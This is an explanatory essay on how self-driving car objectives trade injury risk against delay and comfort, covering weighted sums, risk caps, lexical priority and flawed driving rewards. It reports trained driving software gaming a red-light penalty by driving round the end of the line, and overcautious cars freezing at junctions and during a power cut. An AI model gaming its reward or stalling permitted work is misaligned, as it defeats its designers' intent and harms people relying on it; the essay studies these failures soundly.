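# Specifying the objective of a self-driving car: safety, risk from other drivers, and driving style

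## What a self-driving car's objective is

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. At any moment the car could, for example, keep its speed, slow down, change lanes or stop. The car's objective is the measure the software uses to rank these options. Engineers write it as a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise, and a minus sign turns one into the other. Economists would call it utility. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list half a dozen names from different fields for more or less the same quantity.

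In *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard textbook of the field, Russell and Norvig (2020) use the instruction to reach a destination safely as their example of how hard it is to specify an objective completely. Unlike chess, driving has no built-in objective. Every road carries some risk of injury, so a car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage. Someone therefore has to decide how the car should trade progress towards its destination against that risk. Russell and Norvig also ask how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it must accelerate, steer and brake to avoid shaking up its passenger. They call such questions "difficult to answer a priori".

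Some early self-driving cars had poorly chosen objectives. Very cautious cars drove too slowly and braked so often that passengers felt sick, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told the magazine that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car stalled because it was programmed to avoid contact with moving objects.

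Knox and colleagues add other considerations to these three questions: obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, pollution, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. They also expect the right balance to differ between regions and manufacturers, because different people have a stake in the drive.

### How a planner picks a path

The planner is the part of the software that applies the objective. It compares possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds and picks one.

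PDM-Closed is a simple, hand-written planner that researchers often use as a baseline. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a larger system. The planner generates 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side of it. It then predicts where other road users will be, on the crude assumption that they keep their present speed and direction. It simulates how the car would move under each plan, scores the results for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.

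Then the cycle starts again. In the simulator used to train driving software in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), each car makes a new choice every tenth of a second. A planner that works at this pace carries out only the first moments of each plan before replacing it with a new one.

Hand-written planners are old but still work reasonably well. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) took UniAD, a model that learned to plan from recordings of human driving, and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners, keeping its perception unchanged. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The difference was large when a car was stationary in the road. UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best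 textbook planner hit it in 13.

The objective can only rank the candidates that the planner generates. PDM-Closed can shift a car only one metre sideways, which is not enough to pass a van that fills the lane, so the car would stay behind the van however its engineers had set the scoring. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) extended PDM-Closed with candidates along the other lanes of the route. In one scene where the car had to change lanes several times to stay on its route, their method was the only one compared that proposed a lane change. They also found that existing planners did not drive better when given perfect knowledge of what other road users would do.

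### The weighted sum

The usual way to score a candidate is to measure everything that matters about it, multiply each measurement by a weight, and add up. In its simplest form:

cost = *a* × risk + *b* × delay + *c* × discomfort

Risk here means the probability of a harmful event multiplied by how bad it would be. The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest total. Doubling all three weights doesn't change the ranking, so only the ratios between them matter. The most important is the ratio of *a* to *b*, which determines how much delay the planner will accept to reduce risk by a given amount.

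Published planners follow this pattern with variations. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one term for the passenger's preferences about matters such as speed and acceleration, and another for collision risk. The two terms have fixed weights that sum to one. The software can learn that a particular passenger likes to go faster, but this only changes the balance among the passenger's own preferences, not the weight the designers set for collision risk.

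Le Large and colleagues publish the numbers in their objective. Their system first rejects any plan predicted to lead to an at-fault collision (one the car itself would cause) within two seconds. It then scores each remaining plan from 0 to 1 on time to collision, progress and comfort, with weights of 7, 5 and 2. The time-to-collision scale tops out at three seconds, so a plan that loses 1.5 seconds on that scale must score 0.7 higher on progress to break even. Further factors multiply the total and can reduce it to zero, for example if the car would leave the drivable area entirely. One of these factors penalizes standing still, and it halves the score of a plan that covers only a tenth of the distance expected at the car's current speed. Some such penalty is necessary because a stationary car does perfectly on comfort and usually well on time to collision.

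None of these formulas includes a term for injury. They use a proxy, such as time to collision or distance to the nearest car, so their weights imply an exchange rate between injury and delay that nobody wrote down. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had used rewards to train driving software how they arrived at their reward functions. All eight groups that answered had started from a weighted sum, or something close to it, and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Setting the weights may be difficult partly because the quantities come in units with no agreed conversion. Even breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison.

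### A van in the lane

Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's lane. If the car waits, it loses 60 seconds. If it pulls out and passes, it loses no time but adds a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring someone. Count risk in injuries and delay in seconds, treat all injuries as equally bad, and leave discomfort aside. Waiting then costs 60 × *b*, and passing costs *a* ÷ 10,000,000. Passing is cheaper only if

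*a* ÷ *b* < 600,000,000

The car should pass only if its objective counts one injury as equivalent to less than 600 million seconds of delay, or about 19 years. With the same sensors and forecasts, the car will pass if an engineer sets this figure at 10 years and wait if the engineer sets it at 30.

The threshold depends on the circumstances and on whose delay counts. If the van will leave in 6 seconds, the threshold drops to about 1.9 years, and the 10-year car waits as well. It drops by the same amount if instead a bend hides oncoming traffic and raises the chance of injury to 1 in a million. If three more cars are stuck behind, each with one person inside, waiting delays people by 240 seconds in total, and a car whose objective includes them should pass at anything below 76 years. This partly answers the textbook's question about annoying other drivers, since it counts the time they lose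 but no other annoyance.

Actual weights can be far from such figures. In the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, a car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and the waypoints are on average five seconds apart at the speed limit. At the harshest setting, the car loses 2 points for a crash with another vehicle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). This cancels the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The full penalty is larger because the crash also ends the run at that setting, and nobody gets hurt in a simulator, but 40 seconds is still far less than 19 years.

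A real planner would not have the two numbers that make the van example easy. It cannot predict that the wait will last 60 seconds, and it may not be able to detect whether the van is parked. Look's planners treat most stationary vehicles as obstacles to drive around, except those that stand in the middle of the car's own lane and point along it, because they may only be waiting in traffic. One of the planners plans just three seconds ahead, so its sum never includes a minute's wait, and it has to rely instead on the penalty for going too slowly right now.

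### Cars with no written formula

Some companies have given up writing a formula for the objective. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such networks are commonly trained by imitation, learning to reproduce what expert drivers did in the same situation. This requires no explicit reward function, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026).

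Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the choice in a 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Tesla used to work with separate hand-designed modules and found that "codifying human values is really difficult". One of his examples is similar to the parked van. A car on a two-way road can avoid a large puddle only by using the oncoming lane, so the designers have to decide how bad driving through a puddle is compared with the risk of driving on the wrong side of the road. Elluswamy thinks the answer is obvious to anyone who looks at that scene, where the view is clear and the oncoming lane is empty, but very hard to write as a cost function. In a later post, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argued that the network learns human values by training on human data.

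A car driven by a network with no written trade-off between delay and risk still has to wait behind a van that blocks its lane or pass it. If we recorded its choices at a few thousand vans, along with how long each one blocked the lane and how risky it was to pass, the cases where it waited would more or less separate from those where it passed. The boundary between them would show how much risk the car accepts to avoid a given delay. Researchers already use this reasoning to predict human drivers. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes methods that treat a driver's objective as unknown and estimate it from the driver's movements, often as a weighted sum. These methods assume that the driver is rational, and a network may not meet that assumption. If it passes one van and waits behind another in nearly the same situation, no single set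 of weights describes its behavior. Describing the car as if it weighed delay against risk is therefore an approximation, probably a good one for ordinary traffic and a worse one for rare scenes.

Written and learned objectives also overlap more than the debate between companies suggests. The planner in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) adds up terms for safety, comfort, traffic rules and progress that its designers chose, but it learns the weights. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) is an end-to-end system, but it scores a fixed set of candidate paths and takes the highest-scoring one. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, uses large learned models to predict other road users and generate paths, and a separate layer checks each path before the car drives it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the driving model also practises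 in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Someone has to decide how large these are, so the weighing happens in training instead of in the car. Waymo's automatic grader, called the Critic in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), checks safety, traffic law, smoothness in turns and how comfortable the braking feels, which covers most of the textbook's list.

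### What was written and what was meant

Russell and Norvig use the term "value alignment problem" for the task of making a machine's objective agree with what people truly prefer. The problem arises in self-driving cars because the software optimises the objective that its makers wrote down or trained into it, even where that differs from what they meant. Russell and Norvig's remedy is a machine that treats its objective as uncertain and learns about it from people.

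Even a small difference between a car's reward and what people want can matter. Knox and colleagues consider a seemingly sensible reward for progress, measured as the share of the route the car has covered. A car that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Yet the researchers would much rather have a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway to work.

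Sisask and colleagues found such a gap in their own penalty for running red lights. They represented each traffic light as a line across the road and penalised any car that crossed it on red, but at junctions the line covered only the lane leading in. They examined 110 red-light violations by one of their trained models and attributed about 84% to a mismatch between their definition of running a red light and the one in the test. In the remaining 16% or so, the car swung into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the red light without incurring the penalty.

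## Why a strict goal of safety keeps the car in the garage

Russell and Norvig give the garage argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every drive carries some chance of injury, whatever the car does.
2. Leaving the car parked carries a smaller chance.
3. Under a strict safety goal, any plan with less risk of injury beats any plan with more, however much time or comfort it costs.
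4. Therefore a car with a strict safety goal stays parked.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants the car on the road has to reject one of the premises.

Every drive carries some risk. *Artificial Intelligence* mentions bad driving by other people and equipment failure, and better software cannot remove either completely. In *Driving at Perfection*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that systems fail, in reply to a boast reportedly made by people close to Google's self-driving project that "nothing is going to catch this car by surprise." By Smith's rough estimate, American vehicles crashed once every 160,000 miles in 2009. Google's cars would have had to drive more than 725,000 miles without a crash before anyone could say with 99% confidence that they crashed less often than that. For fatal crashes alone, the required distance was 300 million miles. No such test could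 establish a crash rate of zero, because a long run without crashes only shows that the rate is low.

There is a small risk that a parked car will catch fire or be hit by another car, but the argument depends only on parking being safer than driving, which is true for the car considered alone. The passenger, however, still needs to travel. Suppose the trip carries a 1 in 5 million chance of injury in the self-driving car and a 1 in 1 million chance if the passenger drives an ordinary car instead. Keeping the self-driving car in the garage then makes an injury five times as likely. The car therefore stays in the garage if the goal covers only crashes that involve it, but sets off if the goal covers every injury that follows from the decision.

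The wider goal has odd results: the car would drive a passenger who would otherwise take a motorcycle but refuse one who could take a safer train. The planners described above also could not pursue this goal, because they plan a few seconds ahead and have no information about trains.

A strict safety goal would make a car that is already on the road drive very carefully to the nearest place where it could park, rather than stop in a traffic lane, where it could cause a rear-end collision or hold up an ambulance.

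### Out of the garage, at a crawl

If the passenger's alternative to riding in the car is dangerous enough, a car with a strict safety goal will leave the garage. It will still drive at the safest speed on every street, however late the passenger will be. Slowing down makes a crash easier to avoid and less severe, but below the safest speed, the added danger from faster traffic behind outweighs these benefits.

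Near the safest speed, a small change in speed barely affects the risk but still affects the journey time. Suppose the safest speed for a 10-kilometre trip is 20 km/h, so that the trip takes 30 minutes. At 25 km/h it would take 24 minutes and add, say, a 1 in a billion chance of injury. An objective with an exchange rate would favour the faster speed unless it counted one injury as equivalent to more than about 11,000 years of delay. (For the van in the previous section, the threshold was 19 years.) Under a strict goal of safety, the car would stay at 20 km/h unless the passenger was about to lose patience and take the motorcycle instead.

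Google's early self-driving cars can't have had a strict safety goal, because they were on the road, but they were somewhat overcautious. In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, pulled one over after noticing traffic backing up behind it. It was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, according to *The Time the Google Self-Driving Car Got Pulled Over* (Brasuell, 2015). A few months earlier, Chris Urmson, who led the project, had called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be" (Fortune, 2015). They had been braking at even minor threats, and in 12 of their 16 minor accidents a human driver had hit them from behind. Fortune suggests that the caution may have been to blame, but 16 accidents are too few to settle this, and human drivers also rear-end one another.

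### Safely enough

A more natural objection is that nobody who says "safely" means it strictly, so the garage argument applies only to an instruction that nobody gives. People who ask a taxi driver to get them to the airport safely mean safely enough, not at the lowest possible risk however long it takes. The philosopher Martin Smith gives a similar example in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. If a friend felt a headache coming on, many of us would drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, even with a 1 in 100 million chance that the drive would kill someone.

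This is right about ordinary speech, but an engineer writing the objective has to turn "enough" into a number, and that number seems to depend on what the trip is for. Most people would take a bigger risk for a friend with a heart attack than for a friend with a headache. If the acceptable risk rises with what the trip achieves, the objective has to trade safety against the benefits of the trip, which the strict goal was supposed to avoid. Setting the same risk cap for every trip requires that trade-off too, because the only sensible way to choose the cap is to ask what would be lost by lowering it.

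### Safety first, with everything else as a tie-breaker

Many people would like to put safety first without giving up the other goals. The car would compare plans on risk first, and use delay and comfort only to choose between equally safe plans. Philosophers call this lexical priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, defines it as a ranking in which one reason always takes precedence over some lesser good, however much of that good there is. The name refers to alphabetical order, in which words are compared by their second letter only if they share the first.

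For the car behind the delivery van, each plan is a pair of numbers, risk and then delay. Waiting is (0, 60 seconds) and passing is (1 in 10 million, 0 seconds). Waiting has the lower risk, so the car waits. It would wait even if the van were going to stay for a week, because it compares delays only when the risks are equal.

Delay can affect the choice only when two plans carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. A plan's risk depends on the car's speed and position and on the predicted movements of everyone nearby, so two plans that differ in speed will also differ in risk, if only slightly. The car will choose a plan with a risk of 0.3 in a million over one with a risk of 0.3000001 in a million, even if the second plan arrives ten minutes sooner. As a result, the punctuality and comfort goals in the software have practically no effect.

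Ties become common if the software measures risk crudely, as real planners do. All the plans that pass Le Large and colleagues' two-second collision check tie on it, and the weighted scores then decide between them. But choosing a crude measure also means choosing how much extra risk to ignore. If the software rounds every risk to the nearest one in a million, the car may accept almost one in a million of extra risk to save a second.

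Treating plans as tied whenever their risks are close causes worse trouble. Imagine a car that ignores any difference in risk smaller than 1 in a million and has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Risk of injury (per million) | Journey time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 10 minutes |
| B | 1.6 | 8 minutes |
| C | 2.2 | 6 minutes |

Plan B beats plan A because it is faster, and plan C beats plan B for the same reason, but plan A beats plan C because it is safer. Every plan loses to another, so the car has no best plan to pick.

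An engineer might instead keep the weighted sum and make the weight on injury infinite. But infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so creeping through a junction and racing through it on red would both receive an infinite penalty, and the planner would have no basis for preferring either. Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs with a 20%, a 1% and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. With an infinite penalty for death, all three are equally acceptable. Lexical priority avoids this result because it compares the probabilities directly. However, it still forbids the drive to the pharmacy, because driving carries some risk of death and leaving a friend with a headache carries none.

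Standard decision theory excludes lexical priority by an assumption called continuity. Take three outcomes, from best to worst: arriving on time, arriving late, and injuring someone. If continuity holds, there is some small chance of injury at which a gamble between arriving on time and injuring someone is exactly as good as certainly arriving late. That chance gives the exchange rate between lateness and injury. Martin Smith does not find continuity obviously right, because many people would say that no minor benefit justifies any chance of a terrible outcome. But people who say this act against it when they drive to buy painkillers, because the trip carries a small chance of injuring someone.

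### Paralysis and the risk cap

The same problem arises for human drivers. If people had an absolute right not to be put at risk by others, nobody could drive, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. Most other activities would have to stop too. Ethicists who study risk call this the problem of paralysis. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, traces it to the rule that any chance of violating a moral constraint makes an act impermissible. Every act carries some such chance, so the rule forbids them all. Huemer gives the example of keeping promises. Whatever I do next, there is a small chance that it will break a promise I have forgotten. If breaking promises is absolutely wrong, and any chance of doing so counts, then everything I could do is wrong. A strict safety goal is slightly milder because it ranks options instead of forbidding them, so the car always has a permissible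 option, which is to park.

Some philosophers try to solve this problem while keeping rights central. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) proposes principles that consider the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them. A simpler idea is to forbid only acts that are certain to do harm. Huemer objects that almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply. Under such a rule, a car could enter any gap if it had even a slight chance of getting through safely.

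That leaves a threshold between zero and certainty. For a car, this is a risk cap. The planner rejects any manoeuvre with more than, say, a 1 in a million chance of injury, and chooses among the rest according to its other goals.

The best-known objection to thresholds comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. Someone who thinks it absolutely wrong to kill the innocent might still allow the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold. But if there are two such skiers on separate slopes, the chance of innocence may be just below the threshold for each, while the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. The rule then permits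 shooting either skier but forbids shooting both. Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, it should be permissible to do both.

A car runs into this on every trip. Say a trip consists of 100 manoeuvres, each with a 0.9 in a million chance of injury. All of them pass a cap of 1 in a million. The chance of at least one injury on the trip is

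1 − (1 − 0.0000009)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00009

or about 9 in 100,000, which is 90 times the cap. If a single manoeuvre with that much risk is unacceptable, it is hard to see why a trip with the same risk and the same benefit should be acceptable.

The verdict also depends on how the software divides up the driving. A five-second lane change with a risk of 5 in a million fails the cap. Software that makes a new choice every tenth of a second could treat the same lane change as 50 separate choices with a risk of 0.1 in a million each, and all 50 would pass. Lee-Stronach notes more generally that a threshold rule seems to give different verdicts on the same acts depending on whether we describe them one by one or together.

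Capping the risk of the whole trip limits the total, but a car that has used up its allowance after 99 manoeuvres would have to stop just before the last turn because of dangers it has already survived. If the cap instead covers only the risk still ahead, the full allowance is available again after each manoeuvre, and the car can use nearly all of it on the next one.

Martin Smith explores a related idea, that people may ignore any outcome whose probability is below a small threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 50 million, the drive to the pharmacy is acceptable. Smith warns that thresholds like this could make the whole framework collapse, and driving shows one way this could happen. A crash at some junction may have a probability of 1 in a million, but a crash there with a red car at exactly 31 km/h is far less likely, and so is a crash with a blue van at 32 km/h. If the forecasts are detailed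 enough, software could ignore every possible crash by considering each one separately. Smith's remedy is to judge outcomes by how abnormal they would be instead of how improbable. A planner would then need a way to measure what is abnormal on a road.

Lee-Stronach defends absolute prohibitions against these objections and proves that the adding-up problem affects rules that judge an act by its own risks alone. Rules that compare an act with its alternatives can avoid the problem, such as a rule against any act that fails to minimise wrongdoing. The equivalent rule for a car would be to take the least risky option available, which is to stay in the garage.

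The adding-up problem is less serious for an engineer who wants a cap as a backstop than for someone who wants it to mark the line between right and wrong. Lee-Stronach notes that a defender of thresholds could declare one way of dividing up acts to be the right one, and engineers can do this by convention, for example by setting the cap per mile. Dividing a lane change into 50 pieces then doesn't help the car meet the cap, because the risks of the pieces still add up to the same total for that mile. The total can still grow without limit as the car drives farther, so whoever sets the cap has to decide how much risk a mile of driving is worth.

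Even a well-chosen cap on risk must be combined with a rate for trading risk against benefits, such as saved time, below the cap. With only a cap of one in a million, a car could raise its risk from 0.1 to 0.9 in a million to save one second, but could not raise it from 0.99 to 1.01 in a million to reach a hospital.

### When no plan is safe enough

A planner that minimizes a weighted sum can always pick the candidate with the lowest total. If the planner must instead keep risk under a cap, every candidate may fail, and the car then needs a fallback, usually to stop or wait.

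In a 2009 test, a Google car could not get through a four-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop and then take turns. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. Richtel and Dougherty (2015) reported this in the New York Times, in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*. The Week quotes their account and also an expert who said that "the real problem is that the car is too safe", although a car that blocks a junction is not especially safe. The car got stuck because it required near certainty that the others would let it go.

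Google's engineers described a fix at a robotics conference in 2011. The car yields to others according to the rules, but if they don't yield in turn, it moves forward a little to show that it intends to go. Urmson said that driving in the real world would be impossible without this behaviour, according to *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011). Moving forward presumably adds a little risk each time, which Google accepted so that the car could get across.

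Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described a more general form of the problem in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause argue that this happens because the planner forecasts people's movements as if the robot were not there. A dense crowd may have no gap until somebody makes one, and people do make room for someone walking towards them. Uncertainty about where each person will be in a few seconds also makes the robot keep clear of everywhere they might go, but Trautman and Krause argue that this uncertainty has little to do with the freezing.

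The remedy is a planner that forecasts the robot and the people together, so that its forecasts include people making room. Trautman developed it in a doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), and Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested it in 488 runs through real crowds in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. A later version, tested on recordings of pedestrians, was about as safe and efficient as the pedestrians themselves. Distelzweig and colleagues found that perfect forecasts did not improve existing car planners, which is consistent with the need for joint forecasting, although they attribute the result to a shortage of good candidate plans. The remedy is harder to apply to cars, because a car that wrongly predicts someone will step aside may kill them, whereas a robot at walking pace may bump into them.

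A whole fleet can get stuck as well. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo cars froze in the middle of rides, and that videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation before it proceeds, and so many did so at once that a backlog built up. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

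A check like this causes little delay when one car makes it on a quiet day and gets an answer within seconds. In the power cut, many cars needed one at the same time and for the same reason, and each car that waited could hold up the traffic behind it. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. *Artificial Intelligence* favours machines that ask permission when they are unsure what people want. Waymo's cars were instead unsure about a junction, but in both cases somebody has to be free to answer.

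Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. By then, city officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, so there was less to gain from driving. Smart Cities Dive reported that by early January 2026 the company was updating its whole fleet with information about power cuts. Waymo expects this to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively".

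### When the safe fallback injures someone

Two years earlier in the same city, a woman would have avoided some of her injuries if a car had waited for a human. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the reports of an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no passengers. The car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. It might have gone as far as 100 feet, but her body made one of the wheels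 slip, and the software responded by stopping the car.

Cruise's engineers designed the pull-over as a safety measure. It was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this need not be the option with the least risk. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, as Fortune (2024) also reported, and after a minor side impact it may well be sensible to get out of the traffic. But the car pulled forward and dragged the pedestrian, according to the investigators' findings, which Cruise published. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators. It later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

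The car had good reason to stay stopped because it had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and had then braked for an object that it treated as a possible person. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from the remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for the staff would have avoided the dragging entirely.

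Critics had attacked Cruise for earlier incidents in which its cars stalled and blocked traffic. Koopman guesses that this may have pushed Cruise's designers towards clearing the lane quickly, which would explain why the car moved so soon. Critics made the same complaint about Waymo after the power cut. Bryant Walker Smith wants a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition. He doubts that a car should count as fully able to handle its own failures if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

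A self-driving car needs to compare risk and delay when it chooses a fallback, as it does for any other plan. After the car hits something that may be a person, moving off may crush someone, while a short wait only delays the drivers behind it slightly. At an unlit traffic light with a clear view and a growing queue, waiting does more harm than it prevents. Cars that always waited would have jammed San Francisco, and one car dragged a woman along the street because it followed a fixed rule to always clear the lane.

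## How much risk a trip is worth

We can find the exchange rate between risk and other things in any objective by comparing two plans that get the same score but differ in risk. The other differences between the plans must offset the extra risk. For the weighted sum in the first section, the exchange rate was one weight divided by another. It is harder to work out for the rewards used to train driving software, because they combine a crash penalty with points for speed, distance, lane position and arrival.

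Knox and colleagues got around this by comparing whole trips. They took a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and no drive at all, with the car left where it was parked. Most people would put success first, staying parked second and the crash last. If a reward function ranks the trips the same way, then some mixture of successes and crashes scores exactly as well as staying parked. Write *G* for the total score of a trip and *p* for the share of drives that succeed:

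*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)) ÷ (*G*(success) − *G*(crash))

The crash rate in this mixture is the objective's indifference point. For each crash there are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) successful trips, plus the half trip before the crash, so the distance per crash is

km per crash = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a success earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 99. Then *p* is 0.99, and the car completes 99 trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long, that is one crash per 995 km. Someone who drives 20,000 km a year would crash about 20 times, and under this objective their driving would still score no worse than staying parked.

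The penalty has to be much larger to match human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways. That is one crash per 396,000 km, or per 39,600 trips of 10 km, so the penalty for a crash has to be roughly 40,000 times the reward for a successful trip. With 1 km trips and the same reward for each, it would have to be about 400,000 times the reward, so a penalty is hard to interpret without knowing the trip length.

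The indifference point is the worst driving that still scores as highly under the objective as not driving. It doesn't predict how often the car will crash. A car with a penalty of 99 still loses points in every crash, so it will avoid a crash if that loses few points elsewhere.

### Rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They gathered 19 papers on driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and asked the researchers for details missing from the papers. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten, which left nine reward functions to analyse.

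Seven of the nine gave a higher score to the drive that ended in a crash than to staying parked. The other two did not, but they still scored driving above staying parked at very high crash rates. The strictest of the nine scored the two options equally at about one crash per kilometre. That is some 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, which Knox and colleagues estimated by multiplying the usual rate for that age by 37.

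One of the seven came from a 2019 project by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, who trained a car to get through a roundabout. The car earned up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed and lost 10 points for a collision, which is as much as it could earn in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a run ending in a crash halfway round scored about 600 points in total, while staying parked scored −50. Crashing still lowered the car's score, because it ended the run and forfeited the points for the second half, but the car had no incentive to stay parked, however badly it drove.

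Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing junctions is one of the two that got the order right. The car earned 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds. A success then scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second time limit −1. This gives

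*p* = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83

The car breaks even at one crash for every five successful crossings, or one every 110 metres.

The same reward also subtracts 0.05 points per second, so it penalizes a collision as much as 200 seconds of waiting. For the delivery van in the first section, the threshold was 19 years per injury. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since many collisions injure nobody, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

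An objective can pass one of these tests and fail the other, because the indifference point determines whether the car sets off, while the exchange rate between risk and delay determines how it drives. An objective that gave one point for arriving, took away 40,000 for a crash and ignored time would match human drivers at the indifference point but make the car drive far too slowly.

Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several of the papers, though they expect other assumptions would give the same overall result. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world standards. The nine were research projects that trained their software in simulation, so they are weak evidence about the cars companies put on the road. But they show how easily a skilled researcher can choose an absurd exchange rate without noticing, because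 adjusting a reward by trial and error doesn't require asking what a crash is worth.

Many of the rewards were also hard to interpret because they gave points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. Knox and colleagues call the practice reward shaping and warn that it can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically. The car then accepts extra risk to stay in its lane, which nobody wanted as a goal in itself.

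### Why researchers keep the penalty low

A reasonable argument for lenient penalties is that they keep the software driving long enough to improve. Early in training, it crashes the car constantly. If each crash deducts 40,000 points, the software learns to stop moving, which is the right choice given how badly it drives, but then it never gets the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues reply that the objective describes the task, which doesn't change with the learner's skill. They suggest starting from software that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small fraction of the true penalty and raising it as the driving improves, so that it reaches its true value by the end of training.

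I think this answers the defence in principle, but it may be hard to do in practice. A car that drives as well as a person would crash once in about 40,000 ten-kilometre trips, so near the end of training it would almost never receive the large penalty for crashing. Knox and colleagues did not show that software can learn from a reward that passes their tests, and left that to later work.

### Penalising danger before the crash

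Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tried to build a better reward. They begin with a car blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait until the obstacle was gone, but a trained car may drive into it, because the points it loses by waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. A larger penalty would help, but they argue that the underlying problem would remain, because the car would still get no warning until it hit something.

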